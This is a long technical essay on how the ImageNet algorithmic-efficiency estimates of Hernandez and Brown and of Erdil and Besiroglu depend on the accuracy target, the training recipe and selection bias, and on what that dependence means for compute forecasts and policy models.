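Hernandez and Brown measured a doubling time of 16 months at AlexNet-level accuracy, almost twice the nine months from Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model. Erdil and Besiroglu think their faster estimate is probably closer to the truth, and suggest two reasons for the difference.

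The later paper's own results contradict one of its explanations for the earlier study's slower progress, which is that the earlier study chose a low accuracy target. Its table gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60%, which is shorter than nine months. With the published coefficients, no target, however low, has a halving time of more than about 7.9 months. The paper also mistakenly gives AlexNet's error rate of 36.7% as its accuracy, but even a target of 36.7% would have a halving time of 7.8 months.

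The measurements at higher accuracy don't support the explanation either. For retrained networks, Hernandez and Brown published doubling times of 16 months at AlexNet level and 17 months at ResNet-50 level. The fitted model gives 7.1 months at ResNet-50's accuracy of about 76%, not much less than its 7.7 months at 60%. Both sets of estimates change little between the two targets, but the model's times are less than half as long at each.

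The other reason Erdil and Besiroglu suggest is that re-implemented networks benefit from improvements in general software. When Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet, they used modern libraries that run standard operations on graphics chips much faster than the software of 2012. If the old network already benefits from this progress, a comparison with new networks will miss it.

But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and most of the compute estimates for the 124 models are also operation counts. Faster libraries mostly leave these counts unchanged, so they could affect only the estimates that started from hours of chip time. If a library raises a chip's utilisation from 30% to 60% and the researcher still assumes 30%, the estimated compute is half its true value, and the newer network looks twice as efficient as it is. This would add an error to the fitted estimate rather than reveal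 progress that the earlier study missed.

A better explanation is that the fitted model extrapolates at low targets. It implies a gain of about 2,000-fold at 60% accuracy from 2012 to 2019, whereas Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain at a slightly easier target. The model predicts that reaching 60% should have taken 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by 2019. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in their study, needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP counted the same way, or 65 times as much. Careful tuning for short training runs could close part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

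Networks with so little training compute are rare in the literature, because researchers seldom publish a recent network that only matches AlexNet. The fitted line at 60% therefore relies on later networks that were larger and more accurate. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down. If so, the true gain at a low target is smaller than the model implies. The intuition that progress is slower at low targets could then be right, but for a reason the model leaves out.

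Chance could also explain the whole difference, since 16 months lies within the fitted model's wide interval, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote to its summary.

### Bias in estimates from published networks

The bootstrap interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of networks, not the possibility that the sample gives a systematically wrong answer. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes one way this can happen. Whitfill examines a similar fit for language models, from a 2024 paper that Erdil and Besiroglu co-wrote, and argues that the problem affects almost all estimates of this kind.

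Such fits assume that all groups have equally good methods in any given year. But some groups have better methods than others, and a group may decide how much compute to use after seeing how well its methods work in small tests. Compute and the quality of methods are then correlated, so the fit can't separate their effects.

The direction of the bias depends on how the quality of groups' methods correlates with the compute they use. If groups with better methods also use more compute, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute and underestimates progress in methods. If groups with better methods use less compute because they need less of it to match their rivals, the fit overestimates progress. Whitfill considers both plausible. In simulations with the years and dataset sizes from the language-model study, a true rate of progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the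 correlation was 0.5 and at 93% when it was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much the simulations assume groups differ.

For language models, Whitfill could compare the fit with experiments in which researchers changed the amount of data and kept the methods the same. The experiments gave a data coefficient of about 0.37, while the fit gave about 0.04. Since the fit divides the yearly improvement by this coefficient, a value nine times too low would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting this would lengthen the language-model study's halving time from about eight months to about six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the coefficients could differ for many other reasons. The language-model study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset.

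Anson Ho, the lead researcher of that study, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The study's original 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. After a data update, the post gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold gains a year, which corresponds to halving times of 2 to 21 months. The central estimate stayed the same. The interval for image classification could also be too narrow.

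For ImageNet, the selection of networks probably biases the estimate towards faster progress. A network trained with little compute usually gets published only if its accuracy is impressive for that amount of compute, while a very large one can get published for its accuracy alone. Taking the best models from each paper strengthens this effect. Low compute would then be correlated with better methods in the dataset, which makes progress look too fast.

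Results from single families of networks, like the experiments that Whitfill used, offer a rough check on the compute coefficient, which is 0.154 when fitted to all 124 models. With the fitted accuracy ceiling for 2019, and assuming that each family trains for a fixed number of epochs, Tan and Le's two ResNets imply a coefficient of about 0.23, and their EfficientNets from B0 to B7 imply about 0.30. If the yearly coefficient is unchanged, these higher values give a halving time of 12 to 15 months instead of 8, which would remove most of the disagreement with Hernandez and Brown. But with a ceiling of 91%, which is also within the interval, the same networks imply coefficients of only 0.17 to 0.18, close to the fitted value. The low fitted ceiling therefore has to be right for this check to support the view that 8 months is too short.

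Another problem is that compute budgets also grew over time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers usually calculate progress in methods as the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. This works if better methods make compute more effective by the same factor at every scale. As an extreme counterexample, they describe methods that improve results only when there is enough training compute to use them. The standard calculation would show steady progress in methods while compute kept growing, but if compute stopped growing, results would eventually stop improving.

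Gundlach and colleagues suggest that something similar happened with language models. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and a few designs that work especially well at large scale could account for most of the gains that earlier fits attributed to time. If image classification had such designs, part of the yearly coefficient of 0.159 would reflect larger training runs rather than a steady supply of new ideas. The nine-month halving time would then apply to networks whose compute kept up with growing budgets, and it would be too short for a low, fixed target such as AlexNet's accuracy.

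Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly assign methods or compute, or data in which researchers' compute use changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the methods. Retraining old and new networks to a common target, as Hernandez and Brown did, avoids much of the selection problem because the experimenter measures the compute each network needs instead of inferring it from how much its designers chose to use.

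## Can older methods reach higher targets at any cost?

Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks until they matched AlexNet. The reverse test would train AlexNet until it matched a newer network. With AlexNet's original training recipe and the standard ImageNet images, extra compute seems to raise its accuracy by no more than a point or two, so no amount of compute would reach higher targets and the test would give no finite compute ratio. But newer recipes have raised the accuracy of old architectures by 3 to 6 points. For ResNets, some comparisons that had no finite ratio now have a ratio of about two.

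### Longer training and larger networks

Training AlexNet for more epochs on a fixed dataset only repeats the same photographs. *Label Refinery* (Bagherinezhad, Horton and colleagues, 2018) trained it for 200 epochs, more than twice the usual 90. The network reached 57.9% top-1 and 79.4% top-5 accuracy, compared with 56.5% and 79.1% for PyTorch's version. For most classes, it labelled about 86% of the training images correctly, so it had little left to learn from them. This is overfitting, in which a network learns details of the training images that don't help with new ones.

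The other old networks also end at different levels. These are their final top-5 accuracies:

| Network | Hernandez and Brown's runs | PyTorch's versions |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 79.1% |
| VGG-11 | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 92.9% |

With these recipes, AlexNet, VGG-11 and GoogLeNet cannot reach a target of 92.9% with any amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that easy targets make progress look small because early models can easily reach them with extra compute. For AlexNet with its own recipe, extra compute brings only a very narrow range of targets within reach.

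Enlarging the network raises accuracy more than training it longer, up to a point. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes that making AlexNet's design deeper raises accuracy substantially. VGG-19, a much deeper network of this kind, reached 71.4% top-1 accuracy in Bagherinezhad and colleagues' runs.

Adding layers to a plain network, one without shortcut connections, eventually stops helping. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes how He and colleagues trained plain networks with 18 and 34 layers. The deeper one did worse, even on the training images, so overfitting can't be the reason. Training did not make effective use of the extra layers. With shortcuts added, in the form of residual connections, the 34-layer network did better than the 18-layer one.

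### Three meanings of "old method"

Whether an old method can reach a target depends on what the term covers. It could mean:

- the exact network, trained with its original recipe
- the architecture, at any size and with any recipe
- everything that researchers knew in a given year, with as much compute as they could use

Researchers can test the exact network and see its accuracy level off, but they can't directly test what was possible with the knowledge of a given year. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team could have done in 2012 with a large amount of compute, but nobody can observe that. One approximation would be to have physicists and mathematicians who don't know modern machine learning work on the problem without access to modern results, which Hernandez and Brown expected to be very expensive.

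Such a team might also have taken years to find a use for the compute. *Implementing old methods more vigorously*, an online discussion, suggests that researchers in 2008 with today's computers would still have needed many years to build GPT-3, a language model, because thinking up experiments, writing code and analysing results take longer than waiting for training runs. On this view, working out how to scale up a method is itself an innovation.

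In 2012, AlexNet's creators reached 63.3% top-1 accuracy by averaging the predictions of seven networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined what the layers of such networks respond to and used this to find designs that outperformed AlexNet. A single AlexNet's accuracy therefore understates what the field could do at the time, but the true limit is unknown.

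Hernandez and Brown settled on a definition of "scaling up" between these meanings. It allows more compute, the extra parameters that go with it, enough extra data to avoid overfitting and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Because this definition lets the dataset grow, the limit that stops AlexNet on ImageNet doesn't apply. However, they measured all their multipliers on the fixed dataset.

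### Old architectures with new recipes

The architecture is the most useful of the three meanings to test, because researchers can retrain it. *FBNetV3* (2020) used an automated search to find a good training recipe for one of its own networks, then applied the recipe unchanged to older ones. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) developed recipes specifically for ResNet-50 and also tried them on other networks. The table gives top-1 accuracies, with the 600-epoch recipe in the last column.

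| Architecture | PyTorch's recipe | *FBNetV3* recipe | *ResNet strikes back* recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 62.3% | – |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 76.3% | 76.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% |

With a new training recipe, a single AlexNet comes within one percentage point of the accuracy achieved in 2012 by averaging the predictions of seven networks. ResNet-50 with a new recipe beats the old result for ResNet-152, which uses 2.8 times as much compute per image. The accuracy at which a network levels off with one training recipe is therefore not a limit of its architecture.

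Much of the improvement comes from measures against overfitting. Wightman and colleagues' recipes alter the training images more strongly and sometimes blend two photographs into one. The longer recipes also skip some layers at random during training. These measures make longer training worthwhile, although the gains still shrink. ResNet-50 reached 79.8% after 300 epochs and 80.4% after 600.

The shortest recipe trains ResNet-50 to 78.1% accuracy, two points higher than PyTorch's 90-epoch recipe, with about 43% less training compute. It runs for 100 epochs but uses training images 160 pixels wide instead of 224, which roughly halves the compute per image.

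These results give finite multipliers at targets that ResNet-50 could not reach with its original recipe. The table below compares ResNets with two EfficientNets that Wightman and colleagues trained for 300 epochs. Each entry is the ResNet's compute for a complete training run divided by the EfficientNet's, calculated from the epochs, FLOP per image and image sizes that the researchers published.

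| Old method | EfficientNet-B1 (79.4%) | EfficientNet-B2 (80.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PyTorch's recipe | target not reached | target not reached |
| ResNet-50, longer new recipe | 5.9 (79.8%, 300 epochs) | 8.2 (80.4%, 600 epochs) |
| Larger ResNet, short new recipe | 1.9 (ResNet-101, 79.8%) | 2.0 (ResNet-152, 80.6%) |

If ResNet-50 has to stay the same size, the ratio grows with the target, because the network needs ever longer training for small gains. If the ResNet can grow, the ratio is about two at both targets. The old training recipe probably caused much of the growth in EfficientNet's advantage over ResNet in Tan and Le's figures. The ordinary ResNet-50 now exceeds the 78.8% accuracy of their enlarged ResNet with a quarter of the compute per image.

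The new recipes date from 2021, two years after EfficientNet, so these ratios measure the architecture's contribution and exclude most of the progress in training. The original recipe is the right baseline for measuring total progress between 2015 and 2019. Some of the improvement came before EfficientNet, though. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports 79.3% for ResNet-50 after changes to its training and small changes to its design.

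No single training recipe gives a neutral comparison between networks. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a Transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 scored 79.9% and DeiT-S 79.6% with the first recipe, but they scored 79.2% and 80.4% with the second. A researcher who used only one of these recipes would underestimate the accuracy that the network it wasn't tuned for can reach.

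Even with a fixed recipe, the highest accuracy a model can reach varies from run to run. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the 300-epoch recipe 100 times, changing only the random seed. All the runs reached 79.5% and none reached 80%.

### Help from newer networks and extra data

Old networks improve further when a newer network helps to train them. Training on ImageNet usually uses random crops of each photograph, and a crop may not show the labelled object. Bagherinezhad and colleagues used a trained ResNet-50 to relabel each crop with probabilities for several classes. AlexNet, which had stopped at 57.9%, then reached 66.3%, or 67.2% when the training also included images altered to make the two networks disagree. VGG-19 rose from 71.4% to 75.5%.

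AlexNet's parameters can therefore support an accuracy about nine points higher than ordinary training achieves. Part of the gain doesn't need a newer network. In a series of AlexNets that each learned from the previous one's labels, the fifth reached 61.4%. Bagherinezhad and colleagues also tried ordinary training for as many epochs as such a series takes in total, but accuracy did not improve further.

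A compute comparison would have to include ResNet-50, the helper that labels the crops. One forward pass of ResNet-50 takes about 3.9 billion operations, while a full training step of AlexNet takes about 2.3 billion per image. Labelling the crops therefore takes more compute than training AlexNet on them, even without counting the compute used to train ResNet-50. The 67.2% accuracy is also still below the 69.8% that ResNet-18 reaches with PyTorch's ordinary training recipe.

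With enough changes, it becomes unclear whether a network still counts as the old architecture. *Neural Rejuvenation* (2018) reports 76.3% accuracy for a VGG-16, slightly more than PyTorch's ResNet-50. But that version has batch normalisation and different final layers, and was trained with a procedure that puts inactive units back into use.

Extra training images can also raise the accuracy limit, though a better recipe sometimes raises it as much. ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, reached 79.3% accuracy with its original recipe and 82.2% after training on a billion additional images with unreliable labels. With the *FBNetV3* recipe, it reached 82.6% without the extra images. At higher accuracies, extra images have made a bigger difference. *Revisiting ResNets* cites 88.4% accuracy for Noisy Student, a method that used 130 million unlabelled images. That exceeds the 86% to 88% ceiling that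 Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model implies for the standard training set.

### How to count new capabilities

AlexNet's top-5 error in the 2012 contest was 16.4%, compared with 26.4% for the runner-up. The 44-fold efficiency gain doesn't include this improvement. Hernandez and Brown argue that making a capability possible is probably a larger part of progress than later reductions in compute, and that the 44-fold figure may greatly underestimate progress in image classification.

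They reason that the first system to achieve something often uses far less compute than its predecessors would have needed. Far enough back, the only alternative is brute-force search, which would take astronomically more compute. They suggest that new capabilities might represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more. For example, they guess that the gain over DQN at Go is at least 1,000-fold.

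The direction of this argument is convincing, but the numbers are guesses, and Go differs from ImageNet. A Go program can generate new games for as long as it has compute, so a large but finite ratio is plausible. ImageNet has a fixed number of labelled images, and compute alone can't add more. An undefined ratio can also exaggerate a new architecture's contribution, since retraining the ResNets with a different recipe gave a ratio of about two.

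Comparisons of optimisation software run into the same difficulty when an old program fails to finish. Bixby (2012) tested twelve versions of CPLEX, a program for problems such as scheduling in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each version ran on identical machines and had up to 30,000 seconds for each of 1,892 real-world problems. If a version failed to find the best solution within that limit, Bixby recorded its time as 30,000 seconds.

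This rule assigns every failure a finite time, which makes old versions look better than they were. Suppose an old version would need a year for a problem that a new one solves in 30 seconds. The new version is about a million times faster, but the benchmark records a speedup of 1,000. Hernandez and Brown therefore call the measured progress conservative. In their own study, they started measuring only once AlexNet had reached the target.

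Another part of Bixby's method may raise his result. He compared each version only with the next, on problems that at least one of the two could solve, and multiplied the gains to get a total of more than 29,000. Later comparisons include harder problems that the early versions couldn't solve, and gains tend to be larger on hard problems. The total therefore doesn't measure progress on any fixed set of problems. Similarly, multiplying efficiency gains measured at rising accuracy targets wouldn't give the progress at any one target.

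The measured speed-up can depend heavily on the time limit and on how failures are counted. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from around 2001 with those from about 2020. On a benchmark of 240 problems, the old solvers failed to solve 149 within 24 hours, even on a modern computer. The calculated speed-up was 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as 100 times the 24-hour limit raised it to 8,125-fold.

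Koch and colleagues instead report two results separately. The new solvers were about 50 times as fast on problems that both generations solved, and 62% of the benchmark's problems could be solved only by the new solvers. The equivalent for ImageNet would be to report the efficiency multiplier at accuracy targets both methods reach, and the range of accuracy that only the newer method reaches.

A solver that fails within a time limit can often still succeed if it runs longer. For linear programs, a simpler class of problem, Koch and colleagues' old solvers eventually solved every test problem that the new ones could, given enough time and memory. In such cases the solution time is finite, but the time limit prevents it from being measured. By contrast, AlexNet with its original recipe never reaches 92.9% top-5 accuracy, however long it trains.

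Another solution is to fix the computing resources and compare what each method achieves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes how Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this for programs that solve logic problems. They found that solvers from 2019 running on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on hardware from 2019. Counting solved problems gives a finite result even when some problems remain unsolved. For image classifiers, this would mean comparing accuracy at equal training compute.

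### Targets near 90%

At very high targets, the labels become a problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have several plausible labels. If a network recognised everything perfectly but had to guess between two equally plausible labels on each of those images, it would score about 90% top-1 accuracy. It could score higher only by learning which label the annotators tended to choose.

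Wightman and colleagues also scored their networks on ImageNet-Real, a revised set of labels. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.7% and ResNet-152's from 82.0% to 86.4%, so the gap between them shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7. EfficientNet-B2 and the Transformer ViT-B matched ResNet-50's 80.4% on the original labels, but scored 86.0% and 84.8% on the revised ones. An efficiency multiplier at 88% or 90% on the original labels would partly measure how much compute each network needs to learn the original annotators' labeling habits.

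## What does the choice of target do to forecasts and policy estimates?

Forecasters usually combine growth in computing power with efficiency gains by estimating effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year. A rate of efficiency gain measured at one accuracy level on ImageNet can therefore end up in estimates about AI as a whole, and a small difference in that rate compounds with every year the estimate covers.

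### The 7.5 million-fold estimate

OpenAI found that the compute used for the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by 25, the efficiency gain at AlexNet-level accuracy up to 2018, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. If hardware followed Moore's law, it contributed a factor of 8 to the 300,000-fold growth, and larger budgets and running more chips in parallel contributed the remaining factor of 37,500.

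The estimate implies that someone using scaled-up methods from 2012 would have needed 25 times as much compute to match the largest runs of 2018. But the factor of 25 comes from networks at AlexNet's level of accuracy. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train by OpenAI's count, while a run 300,000 times as large takes about 10²³ FLOP, so the estimate assumes that the gain is the same at both scales. The gain would differ if the old and new methods had the same error floor but exponents of 0.4 and 0.5, as in an earlier example. A 25-fold gain at AlexNet's level would then correspond to about 1,300-fold for the 2018 runs, and effective compute would have grown about 390 million-fold.

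The tasks also differ, since the largest systems of that period played games or processed language rather than classifying images. Hernandez and Brown think a factor of 25 is probably too low for those systems, partly because the compute needed to reach a given translation quality fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. They chose AlexNet-level accuracy because it offered a long trend on a widely used test, and they acknowledge that it may not represent AI in general.

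### Six years at other rates

The table compares several published ImageNet rates by applying each to the same six years and multiplying the result by 300,000, so none of the gains is a new measurement.

| Source of the rate | Doubling time (months) | Efficiency gain over six years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model, slow end of the 95% interval | 25 | 7.4 | 2.2 million |
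| Retrained networks, ResNet-50 level | 17 | 19 | 5.6 million |
| Retrained networks, AlexNet level | 16 | 23 | 6.8 million |
| Fitted model, main estimate | 9 | 256 | 77 million |
| Fitted model, 60% top-1 | 7.72 | 640 | 190 million |
| Fitted model, 84% top-1 | 5.35 | 11,000 | 3.4 billion |
| Fitted model, fast end of the 95% interval | 4 | 260,000 | 79 billion |

The fitted model comes from Erdil and Besiroglu. Its published halving time of 0.67 months at 88% accuracy would give a gain of about 10³² over six years, which is too large to be sensibly used in any forecast.

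Within the fitted model, raising the target from 60% to 84% increases the six-year gain about 18-fold. Changing the method has a larger effect. At roughly AlexNet's accuracy, the fitted model gives a gain 28 times as large as retraining does. The model's uncertainty is larger than either effect, with the ends of its interval for the gain differing by a factor of about 36,000. The upper end is also sensitive to rounding, since using the unrounded lower end of the doubling time, 3.55 months, raises it from 260,000 to 1.3 million.

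The rate of efficiency gains also affects how much of the growth in effective compute a forecaster attributes to better methods. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about a fifth of that growth if efficiency doubles every 16 months, and more than two fifths if it doubles every 5.35 months. This matters for policies that limit access to chips, since they don't directly limit better methods.

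### Economic models that use the ImageNet rate

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI automation could affect the economy, with effective compute as the main input to AI development. It cites halving times of 9 to 16 months from research on images and language, without separating them by accuracy level. Software efficiency initially grows at 70% a year. *GATE*'s equations use this as a continuous rate, so efficiency doubles about every 12 months. If the 70% were ordinary annual growth, doubling would take about 16 months.

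ImageNet also helps to set the model's upper limit on software efficiency. One argument starts from progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, which is equivalent to the nine-month doubling time. *GATE* reasons that a decade at this rate produced a 10,000-fold gain and that another 10,000-fold gain is more likely than not. The same reasoning would give a 180-fold gain with a 16-month doubling time and almost 6 million-fold with 5.35 months. Users can set the limit anywhere from 50-fold to 100 million-fold, a range that includes both results.

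Another argument for the limit uses a much higher accuracy. *GATE* lists the network ViT-H/14 at 89% top-1 accuracy and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. It estimates from a theoretical minimum network size that 10¹¹ FLOP might be enough, which would leave room for ten orders of magnitude of progress. However, the calculation multiplies 400 patches per image by 1,000, the number of classes in ImageNet. Using all 1.28 million training images instead of 1,000 raises the minimum to about 10¹⁴ FLOP and reduces the room for progress to 7.5 orders of magnitude. *GATE* calls the limit highly speculative and acknowledges that effective compute ignores how improvements vary with scale.

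In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. In the model, such a software-driven intelligence explosion happens only if AI takes over further research tasks quickly enough and its efficiency on the tasks it already performs grows faster than research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at 0.92 a year and research labour at 0.86, both as continuous rates. Their ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

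An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The share of simulations with an explosion rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

The rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The decline in the price of running language models, 1.17 a year, gets half the weight. The other three get a sixth each: training efficiency in language models (0.99), the part of that progress that doesn't depend on scale (0.09), and the nine-month ImageNet estimate (also 0.92). The calibration describes the ImageNet estimate as applying to "a fixed performance", without specifying an accuracy target. It mentions a strong dependence on the score level only for the price of running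 language models.

A different ImageNet rate could move the ratio across the threshold of 1. The ratio falls to 0.99 with the 16-month doubling time from AlexNet-level accuracy and rises to 1.19 with a 5.35-month doubling time. If the spread of the estimates stays the same, the efficiency requirement would hold in about 49% of simulations in the first case and 66% in the second, instead of 56%. Crossing 1 means little by itself, because the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07.

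The sensitivity is more of a problem for the paper's policy proposal. Tadepalli calculates that a cap on efficiency progress would rule out an explosion in the model if it lowered the ratio by about 6%. Replacing the nine-month ImageNet rate with the 16-month one lowers the ratio by 7%, even though this input has only a sixth of the weight. A government therefore can't use the model to work out how strict the cap would have to be.

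The model also requires the efficiency of running AI systems, but the nine-month rate is for training. Hernandez and Brown's doubling times of 13 and 15 months for running image classifiers would be a closer match and put the ratio at almost exactly 1.

Epoch AI objects more broadly to such forecasts because progress that depends on scale would slow once training compute stopped growing, however much research the AI systems did. Tadepalli's average partly addresses this by including a scale-independent estimate, which would lower the ratio to about 0.1 if used alone. But Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that language models' efficiency now improves about 10-fold a year, far faster than older forecasts assumed, which would make an explosion more likely. Ho finds the net effect unclear but leans towards thinking an explosion is less likely than he used to believe.

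### Matching the target to the question

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget achieves better performance. On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect moves the curve left and the performance effect moves it up.

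A forecaster estimating how soon a new capability will spread needs the access effect at the accuracy level that leading developers have just reached. AlexNet-level accuracy was at that point in 2012, and ResNet-50-level accuracy roughly was in 2015. The fitted model's 84% target is unsuitable for 2012 because nobody could reach it then.

The choice of target changes forecasts by years. Suppose a small developer can spend a hundredth of what the leader spent, and the computation available per dollar doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips. If better methods halve the compute needed every 16 months (the AlexNet-level rate), the small developer can afford the same result after 5.3 years. With a halving time of nine months it takes 3.6 years, and with 5.35 months (the 84% rate) it takes 2.4 years. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers and governments to use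 this delay to test for dangerous capabilities and prepare defences. A government that relied on the 84% rate would expect less than half as much time as one that relied on the AlexNet-level rate.

Pilz and colleagues attach the nine-month halving time to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, although the estimate isn't specific to any target. The 93% probably comes from the top-5 target of the DawnBench contest, and the published halving time near that level is 17 months. They also report that the cost of training to 93% fell about 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Over four years, a 17-month halving time accounts for a factor of 7 and better chips for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 7 would have to come from cheaper cloud services, fuller use of the chips or faster progress in methods. Small developers care about the whole 200-fold drop, so an efficiency multiplier in FLOP covers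 only part of the access effect.

Cunningham and colleagues use a similar fixed target for language models. They report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. That figure measures how much less compute an old capability now needs, but not how much the best methods improve a very large training run.

For that question, the target has to be at the frontier. Old methods may never reach it, and even when a multiplier exists, it doesn't show how much performance improves. Suppose an old and a new method both level off at 15% error, and the new one needs a quarter of the compute at every target. The multiplier is then always 4, but in the units of the earlier example, the new method lowers the error from 35% to 25% with 100 units of compute and only from 17% to 16% with 10,000. Pilz and colleagues similarly conclude that near a performance ceiling,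 leaders gain little from further efficiency while smaller developers keep catching up. Their example is handwritten digit recognition, where accuracy has been above 99% since the early 2000s. ImageNet's ambiguous labels put it in a similar position at around 90%.

Some techniques have an access effect but hardly any performance effect. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. At that level of performance, the gain is more than 30-fold, excluding the compute used to train the teacher. But distillation doesn't help the teacher's developer train a better model than the teacher on the same budget.

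If improvements depend on scale, small and large developers also progress at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for language models of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over six years, these rates compound to 11-fold and about 240-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods has benefited developers with a lot of compute more than small ones. Applying a frontier rate to small developers would then overstate how fast capabilities spread, while applying a rate from a low target to the leaders would understate their gains.

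Scale dependence also undermines the formula for effective compute, which multiplies efficiency by compute. Under this formula, doubling either one has the same effect on capabilities, so researchers can measure the effect of more compute and assume that better methods have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this works only if better methods bring the same gain at every scale. Otherwise, data on larger training runs show the effect of compute alone. They still make this assumption in their own calculation, for lack of a better alternative, and ask AI companies to publish efficiency estimates at several scales.

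### Ways of reporting a gain

Reporting several targets is the easiest improvement, because one training run provides an epoch count for every accuracy the network reaches on the way to its final one. Hernandez and Brown could have calculated multipliers at several accuracies below AlexNet's without any more training. However, a network's size and learning-rate schedule suit some targets better than others, so a fair comparison needs separate runs for each target, which multiplies the compute required.

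Plotting accuracy against the compute used so far in training avoids choosing a target. Hernandez and Brown did this for several networks. At every amount of compute, GoogLeNet was more accurate than AlexNet, and ResNet-50 was more accurate than VGG-11. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet at every accuracy that both reached, but its final accuracy was higher, which its multiplier of 0.72 does not reflect. However, each curve is for a single network, and drawing the best curve for a whole design requires training it at many sizes, the largest of which take a lot of compute. A curve is also harder to use in an economic model than a rate. Hernandez and Brown suggest that researchers publish their learning curves along with their training compute. This would take almost no extra work, and later comparisons would no longer require re-implementing old networks.

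A multiplier expressed as a function of compute would be more useful to a forecaster with a particular compute budget. From an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers and LSTMs, Epoch AI gives a gain of 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But it is easy to extend a fitted function too far, and extending this one to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. The function also applies to only one old method, and the gain over any other would have to be measured separately.

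*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests measuring the gain in capability at a fixed amount of compute, and repeating this for budgets of different sizes. The gain is always finite, even if the old method could never match the new one. It measures the performance effect directly and would show whether large budgets benefit more. The paper leaves this to future work because it requires models from the same period with very different amounts of training compute, and few such models exist.

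Whatever the format, researchers can list the methods that never reached the target. A one-line list keeps readers from mistaking a missing multiplier for an enormous one. It should give each network's training recipe and longest run, since a newer recipe can let a network reach the target.

There is still a good case for one simple number. Models such as *GATE* need a rate to combine with investment and hardware trends, and Hernandez and Brown wanted a measure that a wide range of decision makers could use. Giving a rough figure can also be more honest than giving a detailed one. Epoch AI prefers to say that language model efficiency improves "several times per year", because estimates from different methods agree on little beyond that. For ImageNet, the interval of 4 to 25 months easily includes the fitted rates at both 60% and 84%, so a forecaster who uses the whole interval gains little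 by choosing between them.

Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train a network to 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet fell about 44-fold, or 30- to 59-fold under other reasonable ways of counting. The 44-fold figure is misleading when people repeat it without that range, the accuracy target or the dates.
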